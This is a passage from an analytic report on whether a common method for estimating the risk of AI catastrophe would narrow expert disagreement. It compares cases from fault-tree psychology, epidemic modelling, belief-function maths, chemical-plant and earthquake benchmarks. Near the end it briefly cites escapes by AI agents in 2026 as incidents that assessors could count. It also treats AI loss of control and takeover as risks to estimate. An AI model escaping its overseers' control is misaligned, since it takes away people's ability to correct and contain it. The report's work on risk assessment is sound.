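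| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students spread most of the missing failures over the branches they could see. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did somewhat better but still gave the last category less than half its correct share. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject also made smaller errors but did not fully correct for them.

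Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Whoever drafts a shared model could therefore shift the estimates by choosing how to divide the branches, without proposing any numbers.

These experiments compared average answers and did not test whether a shortened tree makes people agree more, but it could. Suppose A and B both put the route in their agreed model at 1%. A thinks other routes add ten percentage points, and B thinks they add nothing. The method gives a spread of 1, although A believes the total risk is 11% and B believes it is 1%.

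Negotiators could add an entry for all other routes, but the car experiments suggest that assessors would set it too low. It would also have the least evidence of any input. Each side could instead draw up its own structure before seeing the other's. That would expose missing routes, but it could also widen the reported range and start a dispute about which structure to use, as has already happened with one model of AI takeover.

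## Two views on which the range need not narrow

If each side builds its own model of the same danger, governments will probably get several different answers. Some risk researchers see little harm in that. They value a common method for showing where people disagree and which safeguards would help, even if the estimates stay far apart. Others think a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for, so they care less whether the estimates converge.

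### Learning from several models

Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for building several models of one risk. First, different decisions call for different models. To tell whether a system has crossed a limit, an analyst needs a model that describes clearly what happens near the limit. To choose a safeguard, the analyst needs a model of how each one interrupts the path to harm. Second, analysts can learn by comparing results. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, those answers deserve more confidence, and if they diverge, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. Weather forecasters also give more weight to models that have predicted well, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to test risk models against.

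Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, tried the approach on COVID-19. In mid-2020, 16 research groups applied 17 models to the same hypothetical US county of about 100,000 people. They compared four policies for non-essential workplaces: reopening at once, reopening two weeks after cases peaked, reopening when cases fell to 5% of the peak, and staying closed for six months. The groups discussed the anonymised first-round results and then submitted new ones.

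In the first round, the groups even disagreed about how many days workplaces would be closed under the strictest policy, because they counted from different dates. The discussion removed that difference. Projected infections still varied widely in the second round, but the models mostly ranked the policies in the same order, with longer closures leading to fewer infections and deaths. The combined median was 8,527 infections if workplaces stayed closed and 48,100 if they reopened at once.

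Finding out why the projections differed was harder. Each group had filled in a detailed checklist of its assumptions, but Shea and colleagues found nothing there that obviously explained the differences. Models with different structures have no matching steps to compare, so governments that keep several models may see that the results differ without learning why.

### Comparing an estimate with a limit

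How much a wide spread matters depends partly on where the tolerable level lies. In a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group concerned about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If the risk is the same in each of the 77 years, the annual figure is:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1/77)

This gives about 2.9 in 1,000 for the concerned group and 1.6 in 100,000 for the sceptical group. The table compares these with five possible limits.

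| Tolerable risk per year | Sceptical group's verdict | Concerned group's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | Acceptable | 2.9 times too high |
| 1 in 10,000 | Acceptable | 29 times too high |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 times too high | 290 times too high |
| 1 in a million | 16 times too high | 2,900 times too high |

The groups reach opposite verdicts if the limit is anywhere between about 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 350. Outside that range they reach the same verdict, although their estimates are just as far apart. A small spread can also block a decision if the limit falls within it. Two assessors who estimated 0.9 and 1.1 in 10,000 would disagree about whether the risk exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000.

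Groups that agree a risk is too high can still disagree about what to do. With a limit of 1 in a million, a safeguard that cut the risk twentyfold would satisfy the sceptical group, but the concerned group would still think the risk about 145 times too high. The sceptical group could also work out in advance that such a strict limit would rule out systems it considers fairly safe, and refuse to accept it. The groups would then argue about the limit instead of the estimates.

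The result also depends on when people expect the danger. If the sceptical group placed all of its 0.12% within a single decade, the risk in those years would be about 1.2 in 10,000 a year, which is over the 1 in 10,000 limit even though the total by 2100 is the same. A common method would therefore need to specify how assessors spread a long-term estimate over the years.

### Agreeing on what would help

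Governments also have to choose between safeguards, and they may not need to agree on the level of risk to do so. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting a limit may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, while rougher or lower-bound estimates may be enough to prioritize safeguards.

Models of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa support this. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* (Probert, Nicol and colleagues, 2022) reports that the models' projections varied widely, but that the models largely agreed on how the control measures compared. Engineering teams that assessed the same chemical plant have also agreed more on which dangers were worst than on how likely those dangers were.

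Probert and colleagues propose combining the models' rankings by vote instead of averaging their projections. In their example, four models predict outcomes of 0, 200, 10 and 20, and any result below 25 favours the first of two actions. Three models favour the first action, but the average is 57.5, which favours the second. They tested four voting rules on 37 Ebola models and four models of foot-and-mouth disease, and every rule led to the same measure as the average projection. However, adding models that always favoured one measure made the rankings less reliable. Governments that used this method would have to agree on whose models to count.

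Rankings may not agree as well for AI, because AI safeguards are more varied than the four COVID-19 policies. Those policies differed mainly in how long workplaces stayed closed, so almost any model in which people infect each other at work would put them in roughly the same order.

Assessors A and B would agree on the ranking of safeguards as long as they used a single chain of steps and expected the same proportional effect from each safeguard. Halving the probability of any one step halves the total, whatever the other numbers are. Their rankings can differ if there are several routes to catastrophe. Suppose A puts the risk from loss of control at 19% and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1%, while B puts them at 0.02% and 0.08%. One safeguard halves the first risk and another halves the second. On A's estimates, the first safeguard cuts risk by 9.5 percentage points and the second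 by 0.5, so A would start with loss of control. On B's estimates, the cuts are 0.01 and 0.04 points, so B would start with pandemics.

People can broadly agree about a particular AI danger. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Both groups expected such measures to reduce the risk substantially.

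Even here, the level of risk matters once there is a limit on what is acceptable. The safeguards would bring the risk below a limit of 1% a year, but not below a limit of 0.1%.

### The cost of a safeguard

The main objection to relying on rankings is that safeguards cost money and delay useful technology, so whether a safeguard is worthwhile depends on how much risk there was to remove.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000,000 units of currency. The concerned group puts the annual risk at 2.9 in 1,000, so its expected loss is 2,900 units a year. The sceptical group puts the risk at 1.6 in 100,000, so its expected loss is 16 units a year. The table shows what each group would gain from two hypothetical safeguards, after subtracting their cost.

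| Safeguard | Cost per year | Net gain, concerned group | Net gain, sceptical group |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, which removes 50% of the risk | 5 | 1,445 | 3 |
| Y, which removes 90% of the risk | 100 | 2,510 | −86 |

Both groups agree that Y removes more risk. The concerned group would choose it, while the sceptical group would choose X and consider Y a waste of money. The groups agree on buying a safeguard only if it is cheap, because the sceptical group values halving the risk at no more than 8 units a year.

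The same problem arose in the outbreak studies. In the COVID-19 exercise, the ranking of policies reversed when Shea and colleagues looked at days of closure instead of health, and no policy did well on both. They note that the size of an effect determines whether its benefits outweigh its costs. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) combined 37 Ebola models with 27 sets of assumptions about how much effect money would buy. Which measure was best depended on how effective the measures were and on the budget, as well as on how the disease spread.

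Li and colleagues also calculated the value of information, which is how much a decision would improve if someone resolved an uncertainty first. For Ebola, the right information could have cut the expected number of cases by more than half. The same calculation can show whether it's worth finding out which group is right about AI.

Suppose a government thinks each group is equally likely to be right. On average, Y gains it 1,212 units a year and X gains it 724, so it chooses Y. If it learned that the sceptical group was right, it would switch to X and save about 89 units a year. Because there is a 50% chance of that, learning which group is right is worth about 44 units a year. This government can reasonably adopt Y now, since it would lose far less by paying for an unnecessary safeguard than by going without a necessary one.

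So a wide spread of estimates need not stop one undecided government from acting. Two governments that are each sure of a different estimate have a harder problem, because one will want Y and the other X.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may have good evidence on both sides or may know almost nothing. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that policymakers should ask for more than a single number so that they can tell these cases apart. Lohn is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and co-authored the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues.

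The proposal depends on the difference between randomness and ignorance. Imagine a six-sided die with three visible faces. One has a star and two are blank, and nobody knows what is on the other three. There are three reasonable answers to questions about the next roll:

- **Belief** in a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one.
- **Plausibility** of a star is 4/6, because only two faces are known not to have one.
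- **Probability** of a star is 1/3 for someone who assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones.

For an AI catastrophe, Lohn would record how certain someone is that it will happen (C), how certain they are that it won't (N), and how much they don't know (I). The three numbers add up to 1, and the other measures follow from them:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

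The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Without ignorance, I is zero and all three measures are equal.

Evidence for a claim and evidence against it are separate in this system. Lohn uses the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses someone of murder. The testimony supports a Belief of 0.8 in the suspect's guilt. The remaining 0.2 covers the possibility that the witness is unreliable, in which case the testimony gives the jury no information, so the 0.2 isn't evidence of innocence.

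Lohn then applies this to the concerned and sceptical groups, using probabilities of 25% and 0.1%, which differ by a factor of 250. The groups could still have the same Belief:

| Group | Certain of catastrophe (C) | Certain of no catastrophe (N) | Ignorance (I) | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

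With these numbers, both groups find the case for catastrophe equally weak. Their figures for the case against it differ by a factor of 333, and they disagree about how much they know.

Lohn invented the triplets to show what is mathematically possible. Based on the groups' stated reasons, Lohn expects that their Beliefs do differ, with the concerned group higher on C and the sceptical group higher on N. If the groups did think as the triplets describe, the triplets would be very useful, because the concerned group would not need to defend a 25% chance of disaster and the sceptical group could concentrate on showing why it is so confident.

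The example is also less surprising than it looks, because a probability fixes only the ratio of C to N. Anyone can scale both down by the same factor and assign the rest to ignorance. Any two people whose probabilities are above zero can therefore arrive at the same Belief, as long as that Belief is no higher than the lower probability.

Converting a triplet back into a probability also requires choosing how to treat ignorance. Lohn's formula leaves it out, but an analyst could instead divide it equally between the two outcomes. The same triplets would then give probabilities of about 25% and 50%. The spread would fall from a factor of 250 to a factor of 2, although no one had learned anything or changed their mind.

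### Combining two experts

Governments would also need a rule for combining triplets from different experts. Lohn takes two experts who put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If the experts are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and multiplying the parts gives:

both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

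both expect no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

they conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest to add up to 1. Belief and Plausibility are then both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Yager proposed this rule in 1987 to answer conflict "with ignorance rather than amplified agreement", in the words of *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026).

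The analyst could instead count everything the experts left over as ignorance, or treat each expert as only 30% reliable. Lohn calculates the results for all three readings.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
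| Certainty, but experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, but experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

In the first reading, changing only the rule moves Plausibility from about 4% to 32%. The choice of reading can matter even more, since two experts who nearly agree can produce a Plausibility anywhere from 4% to 100%.

The two rules' results differ more when the experts disagree more. For the original estimates of 0.12% and 20%, with the remainder of each again assigned to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a Plausibility of 0.03% and Yager's gives 20%. These results differ by a factor of about 670, four times the ratio between the experts' estimates.

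It may seem odd that Dempster's rule turns 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain when this kind of calculation is correct. When neither expert reports any ignorance, Dempster's rule amounts to multiplying their odds. That is right if they have independent evidence and both started from a prior of 50%. Each expert has then found evidence against catastrophe, and the two findings together are stronger than either alone. For any other shared prior, the formula needs a correction:

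combined odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds × (1 − prior) / prior

If both experts started at 10%, the combined estimate is 28%. If they started at 1%, it is 81%, because each has since found strong evidence for catastrophe. The same two answers can give a combined estimate anywhere from 4% to 81%, depending on a prior that neither expert has stated. This supports the relocation view, since the dispute over priors returns when the analyst combines the answers.

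AI experts often read the same research, so their evidence is seldom independent. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. This method takes a geometric mean of their figures and rescales it. For estimates of 0.12% and 20%, with no weight assigned to ignorance, it gives 1.7%, while Dempster's rule gives 0.03%. An analyst who isn't sure how far the experts' evidence overlaps could defend a figure between the two.

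*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) notes that Dempster's rule can produce stranger results when sources conflict strongly. Suppose one expert gives no harm a 99% chance and moderate harm 1%, while another gives extinction 99% and moderate harm 1%. Dempster's rule makes moderate harm certain, because it is the only outcome that both consider possible. Yager's rule assigns 99.99% to ignorance, which summarizes their views more fairly but is of little use to a government.

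Lohn acknowledges that the choice between rules is an important shortcoming and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Lohn mainly wants to communicate risk better, and asks that policymakers keep requesting probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Those two questions could help A and B understand each other even if nobody combined the answers.

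Turning the answers into an official figure is harder to justify. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, searched about 370 publications and found that analysts often choose a way of representing uncertainty without explaining why. They also distinguish incomplete knowledge from a deeper ignorance, in which people can't describe the possible outcomes or mechanisms. Someone looking at the die knows it has six faces and that three are hidden, but nobody knows how many unseen routes to an AI catastrophe there are. It is therefore hard to say what an ignorance of 0.5 or 0.998 would measure.

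### Which number the limit applies to

Governments that adopted this format would still need to decide which of its three numbers must stay below the tolerable level. Suppose the limit is 1% by 2100 and the two groups hold the triplets that Lohn invented for them. If the limit applied to probability, the risk would be acceptable to the sceptical group and 25 times the limit for the concerned group. Both groups would allow the system if the limit applied to Belief, which is 0.05% for each, and both would forbid it if the limit applied to Plausibility, which is at least 50% for each.

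The groups can therefore agree on either verdict without changing their views. A limit on Belief favours developers, because it allows a system until someone produces evidence of danger. A limit on Plausibility favours those who fear AI, because a developer would have to show with 99% certainty that there will be no catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues say that limits may call for upper-bound estimates, which suggests using Plausibility. But a government that puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions would choose Belief.

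## What shared procedures did for chemical plants and earthquake hazard

A shared method can remove only the differences between estimates that come from procedure, as when two teams measure different lengths of the same pipe. Engineers have tried to find out how large those differences are through benchmark exercises, in which several teams independently assess the same installation and compare results.

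### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

One of the most detailed exercises, ASSURANCE, ran from May 1998 to April 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven European teams analysed a real plant that stores ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. Eleven teams had tried something similar between 1988 and 1990 and got very different results. The organisers of that earlier exercise could not trace the differences to their sources in enough detail, so doing this became the aim of ASSURANCE (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*).

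The plant had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to unload. All the teams received the same documents, visited the site once and saw the answers to one another's questions. They agreed on a list of reference accidents to assess, but each team used its own methods, software and failure data. Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before it could happen.

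The six teams' first results differed by factors of 12 to 25,000. The organisers suspected that the way the exercise was run had caused some of this spread, because the teams had little contact with the plant's staff and some of the accident descriptions were ambiguous. They gave every team the same values for several inputs, including the length of each pipe, the hours it was in use and the number of deliveries a year, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the spread before and after, calculated from the teams' figures.

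| Accident | Spread with own assumptions | Spread with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Leak from 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Break in 4-inch pipe to the factory | 12 | 19 |
| Break in 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in 20-inch pipe | 100 | 15 |
| Break in 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
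| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Rupture of refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For the five pipes, the typical spread (the geometric mean) fell from about 370 to 18. For the unloading arms and tanks, it rose slightly, from about 390 to 470. Two unusual answers, one on the truck unloading arm and one on the truck's tank, caused that rise. Without them, the typical spread for arms and tanks would have fallen from about 200 to 96, still a much smaller improvement than for the pipes.

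### Why the pipes improved

The 10-inch pipe shows how agreement on simple facts can remove a huge difference. A team could estimate how often it would break with a short formula:

breaks per year = length in metres × breaks per metre per year × share of the year in use

One team counted 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 hours a year, with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per metre. Another counted 900 metres in constant use, with a failure rate of 2 in 10 million:

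100 × 0.0000001 × 20/8,760 = 0.000000023

900 × 0.0000002 × 1 = 0.00018

These results differ by a factor of about 7,900, although the failure rates differ only by a factor of two. Once both teams used the agreed 10 metres and 8,000 hours, their results also differed only by a factor of two.

This example gives the narrowing view its strongest support, but the disputed facts were unusually easy to settle. In a normal risk assessment, the analysts would have asked someone at the plant, who could have looked up the pipe's length and how often it was used. Agreeing on 10 metres also made the teams consistent with one another, whether or not that was the right length to count.

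The common assumptions narrowed disagreement less for the arms and tanks because the teams had barely disagreed about the facts that the organisers fixed, such as the number of deliveries. They disagreed about failure rates and about which causes to include. Some teams used different databases, and others took different numbers from the same one. For the refrigerated tank, two teams took figures of 5 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million from one source, a factor of 50 apart, because one thought the tank had a protective outer shell and the other thought the outer structure would contain the whole contents.

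### The truck unloading arm

The teams' estimates differed most for the jointed pipe that connects a truck to the plant. Using all the common assumptions, one team expected it to break or come loose about once in 480 years, and another about once in 6.7 million years.

The team with the high estimate had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange (the joint between two pipes) is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure data covered only the first, so the team had to guess how likely the other three were, and its guesses outweighed the figure from the data.

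Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic and point out that the spread would be within two orders of magnitude without it. The other five estimates do differ by only a factor of 40. But nobody checked the estimates against what happens at real plants, so dropping the high one would not necessarily improve accuracy. The team that produced it may have been the only one to take careless drivers and bad connections seriously enough.

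The case also complicates the argument for breaking a question into parts. Using a finer breakdown led the team to three causes that nobody had data on, and moved its answer away from everyone else's.

The opposite happened with the truck's tank. One team had estimated the chance of a catastrophic rupture at about 7 in a billion per year. After the team adopted the common assumptions, its estimate was about 5 in a million, roughly 600 times higher, while the other teams' estimates changed by a factor of two or less. The same assumption can affect different teams' models very differently.

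### What counts as a rupture

The teams also had to calculate how far the gas would spread, and they interpreted the wording of the event differently. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the steel tank would vanish and release everything at once. Others assumed that the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid, and ammonia would escape only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One team modelled a hole covering 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the failure rates. These were specialists discussing a single tank, so negotiators who leave "loss of control" undefined should expect at least as much confusion.

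Another difference came from gaps in knowledge, which experiments could settle but a shared definition can't. If a ship's tank ruptured, some of the ammonia would dissolve in the water and some would evaporate. The teams drew on published work and experimental data, but their estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of how far a lethal concentration would reach in calm weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

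### Agreement on the order and on the verdict

Lauridsen and colleagues found that the six teams that calculated frequencies agreed well on which accidents were most and least likely. In the first round, four of the six ranked failure of the ship unloading arm as the most likely accident, and all six put rupture of a truck's tank at or near the bottom. After recalculating, all six ranked the unloading arm first, although their estimates for it still differed by a factor of about 620. But the team that had raised its estimate for the truck's tank moved that accident from last place to fourth out of eleven.

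The seventh team, which counted barriers, ranked the accidents very differently. It judged rupture of a truck's tank to be among the most likely and failure of the ship unloading arm among the least. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores how strong each one is. So the agreement on ranking depended on a shared kind of method, though not on shared numbers.

The teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population also agreed that the plant was too dangerous. They compared it with a Dutch limit on accidents that kill many people at once:

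highest tolerable frequency per year = 0.001 / N²

N is the number of deaths. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the limit allows accidents that kill up to 10 people. The teams' estimates at that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths, so every team found the plant over the limit even though their estimates differed by up to a factor of 100.

However, this agreement came largely from how the organisers designed the exercise. They invented the population around the plant and made it denser than any European country would allow, because they wanted the differences between the teams to be clear. If a tenth as many people had been at risk and every estimate had fallen in proportion, the range would have been 2 to 200 people, and the teams would have split over whether the plant was acceptable.

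Five teams produced maps that could be compared, showing the risk to a person living near the plant. The zone where the risk of death exceeded 1 in 100,000 a year had an average radius of 125 metres according to one team and 1,310 metres according to another. For a stricter limit of 1 in a million, the range was narrower, from 820 to 1,676 metres. Planners would have had difficulty deciding where to allow houses. European countries use quite different rules for planning around chemical plants, but Lauridsen and colleagues found that a decision could depend more on who did the analysis than on which country's rule was applied.

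### Fixing more in advance

The teams in ASSURANCE shared facts about the plant but not their data or models. Other exercises required teams to share more. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, organised four exercises on nuclear safety, covering system reliability, common-cause failures, human error, and accident sequences. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises all four. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the one on common-cause failures, in which ten teams analysed the backup water supply of a German reactor. The organisers hoped the series would eventually lead to procedures everyone could accept.

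The exercise on human error shows most clearly what happens as organisers remove the teams' choices one by one. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes its three phases. The exercise covered routine tests and maintenance at a German nuclear plant, and fifteen teams took part in at least part of it.

| Phase | What the teams shared | Result |
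|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents, procedures and a video of the tasks | Teams broke the tasks down so differently that nobody could compare the answers |
| 2 | The same two human errors, the same background assumptions and two prescribed methods | Answers were comparable but widely spread |
| 3 | One precisely defined error, with every step done except assigning the numbers | The spread was smaller but still considerable |

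By the third phase, the teams were working with almost the same event, structure and method. They still disagreed because THERP, one of the prescribed methods, supplies error probabilities in printed tables, and the teams picked different tables or different lines of the same table. They had to judge for themselves which line best described a technician checking a valve, so the disagreement had moved to that choice, much as the relocation view predicts.

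Some of the agreement was also less impressive than it looked. The second prescribed method needs a few known probabilities to set its scale, and several teams took them from THERP, which partly explains why the two methods' results overlapped.

Boring and colleagues warn that the teams that divided the tasks most finely tended to miss the most important errors, and that some relied on details the documents didn't support. They also criticise the exercise for comparing single figures without asking how uncertain each team was, since wide error ranges might have overlapped. But Lauridsen and colleagues report that in an early exercise on system reliability, each team's error range was much narrower than the range of the teams' answers, so the teams were more confident than their disagreement justified.

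A smaller experiment by the psychologist Bernhard Zimolong, which Boring and colleagues also describe, did compare estimates with reality. Forty-eight people ran a simulated production line under 12 sets of conditions and failed to service a machine in time at a rate of 0.029. One method had predicted 0.037, and THERP had predicted between 0.016 and 0.024. Both estimated the overall rate well, but when judges ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty, their ranking matched the real one poorly, with a correlation of 0.38. The judges were not experts, so this is only weak evidence against assuming that people always rank risks better than they estimate them. In a later study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had several teams apply each method and compared their predictions with how real crews performed in a reactor simulator.

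### A hydrogen station in two stages

*Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods* (Ham, Marangon and colleagues) describes how nine organisations from seven countries studied an imaginary hydrogen filling station for cars, with housing and a school nearby. The organisers added constraints partway through the exercise.

In the first stage, each organisation worked in its usual way, and the results were almost impossible to compare. Two groups used a coloured grid that combines the likelihood and severity of an accident. One placed more than 20 accidents in the red zone, and the other placed everything in the green zone, where no further safety measures are needed. They had divided the axes differently. The participants also disagreed about basic inputs. Some assumed that escaping hydrogen would always catch fire, while another put the chance as low as 15% for some indoor leaks.

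For the second stage, the organisers specified four leaks, including the hole size, pressure and jet direction, and six organisations calculated the consequences. For a leak from a vessel inside the compressor building, they mostly agreed to within a factor of two on how fast the gas would escape and for how long. But their estimates of the explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, a factor of 60, and 0.3 bar is enough to destroy ordinary buildings.

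Ham and colleagues think the pressure estimates differed mainly because the organisations made different assumptions about the walls. The organisation with the lowest figure assumed the walls would give way early and release the pressure, while those with the highest probably assumed they would hold. One company submitted 0.4 bar from one model and 12 bar from another, so a single group of analysts could produce most of the range.

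Specifying the same leak for everyone didn't bring the final answers together, but it showed where they diverged. After the first stage, the organisers couldn't say which assumptions mattered. The second stage left them with a specific question about how strong a steel container is, which engineers can test.

### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

The largest attempt to resolve a disagreement of this kind concerned earthquakes in the central and eastern United States. Strong earthquakes are rare there, and most of the faults that cause them are hidden, so estimates depend heavily on expert opinion. Two major studies of the hazard at nuclear sites appeared in 1989, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the other by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund.

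Both used essentially the same structure. Experts map the areas where earthquakes may start, estimate how often they occur there, and estimate how strongly each would shake the site:

strong shaking per year = sum over all areas of (earthquakes per year × chance that one shakes the site that hard)

Livermore questioned experts individually and combined their answers, while EPRI organised earth scientists into six teams that shared data and discussed it in workshops. EPRI also used a small set of models for the shaking. At many sites, the two studies' median estimates were fairly close, but Livermore's means were far higher.

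As in the survey of AI researchers, high answers pulled up the mean. One of Livermore's five experts on ground shaking favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the other experts' models did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four experts put the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, roughly 21 times higher. Regulators who used the mean would be acting mostly on the fifth expert's opinion.

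In the early 1990s, Livermore questioned its experts again, this time with better questions about their uncertainty. Its mean estimates fell substantially and moved much closer to EPRI's. This is good evidence for the view that a shared method narrows disagreement, because much of the gap closed when the researchers changed their questions.

The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out what had gone wrong. In 1997 the committee reported that many of the main pitfalls in such studies were "procedural rather than technical in character", and it recommended giving experts distinct roles. Proponents argue for a particular model, and resource experts explain the data. Evaluators must consider all the models, including ones they dislike, and judge how well the evidence supports each. Reviewers follow the work from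 the start instead of only reading the final report.

The committee described four levels of effort. At the lowest, one analyst reviews the literature and assigns weights to the competing models. At the highest, a panel of evaluators meets in a series of workshops, and a facilitator makes them challenge one another and then combines their judgements. The facilitator can weight the experts unequally, which is one way to deal with someone like Livermore's fifth expert.

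SSHAC aimed to represent the whole range of views that informed specialists would hold after examining the evidence, and didn't ask the experts to agree on one number. Two successful studies of the same hazard would therefore report about the same wide range. That is a more modest target than a single agreed estimate, and it may suit governments that expect their experts to keep disagreeing about AI.

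It is less clear whether the procedure itself makes independent studies agree. Livermore's results had moved towards EPRI's before the committee reported. In 2012, the same three sponsors published a joint model of earthquake sources for the region, following the SSHAC procedure, to replace the two older ones. Because the regulator and the industry produced this model together, it doesn't show how closely two groups would agree if they followed the procedure separately.

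Rival governments could also commission a joint study of AI risk, but they would have to trust the facilitator to decide whether an expert with a very high or low estimate was an outlier or the only one who was right. American regulators and electricity companies could accept the same facilitator more easily than the United States and China could.

### What the engineers could look up

The teams assessing the ammonia plant, even those that disagreed most, could start from failure data. Between them, they used 18 handbooks, databases and earlier studies that recorded how often pipes, valves and tanks fail. Earthquake researchers have long records of small earthquakes and a regular pattern that links them to large ones. In a given region, earthquakes one magnitude larger are typically about ten times rarer. Assessors of AI takeover have no failure record like the engineers', and no established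 pattern that links small incidents to a catastrophe.

Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, write that usable failure data are scarce even for chemical plants, partly because companies fear that sharing them would bring publicity and lawsuits. They also consider it virtually impossible to check estimates of very rare disasters by experiment. Analysts' estimates still differ by orders of magnitude, especially when they don't state their uncertainty.

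Pasman and Rogers recommend learning from accidents that almost happened. Analysts count the alarms, small leaks and emergency shutdowns at many similar plants over 20 or 30 years, then estimate how often such incidents would lead to an explosion, using a diagram of how one event leads to another. For a plant with few incidents, a statistical model also uses evidence from the other plants, while allowing for differences between them.

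AI assessors could also count incidents, such as the escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026. But the chemical method works because engineers broadly agree on how a small leak becomes an explosion and can observe many of the intermediate steps. Assessors A and B would first have to agree on how an escaped agent could take lasting control, and on whether more capable systems would behave the same way.

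## Fixed formulas with disputed and with measured inputs: pathogens, carbon and an asteroid

The teams in the engineering exercises disagreed about events, models and data, so their results don't show how much estimates can differ because of inputs alone. Within each of three other cases, people used much the same formula. Scientists multiplied the same chain of probabilities for a laboratory accident, and their results differed by a factor of about 40 million. American governments ran the same economic models of climate damage, and their results differed by a factor of about 50. Space agencies calculated the path of the same asteroid, and their results differed by a factor of less than two.

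### A pandemic from a laboratory

In 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and proposed a simple calculation for influenza:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

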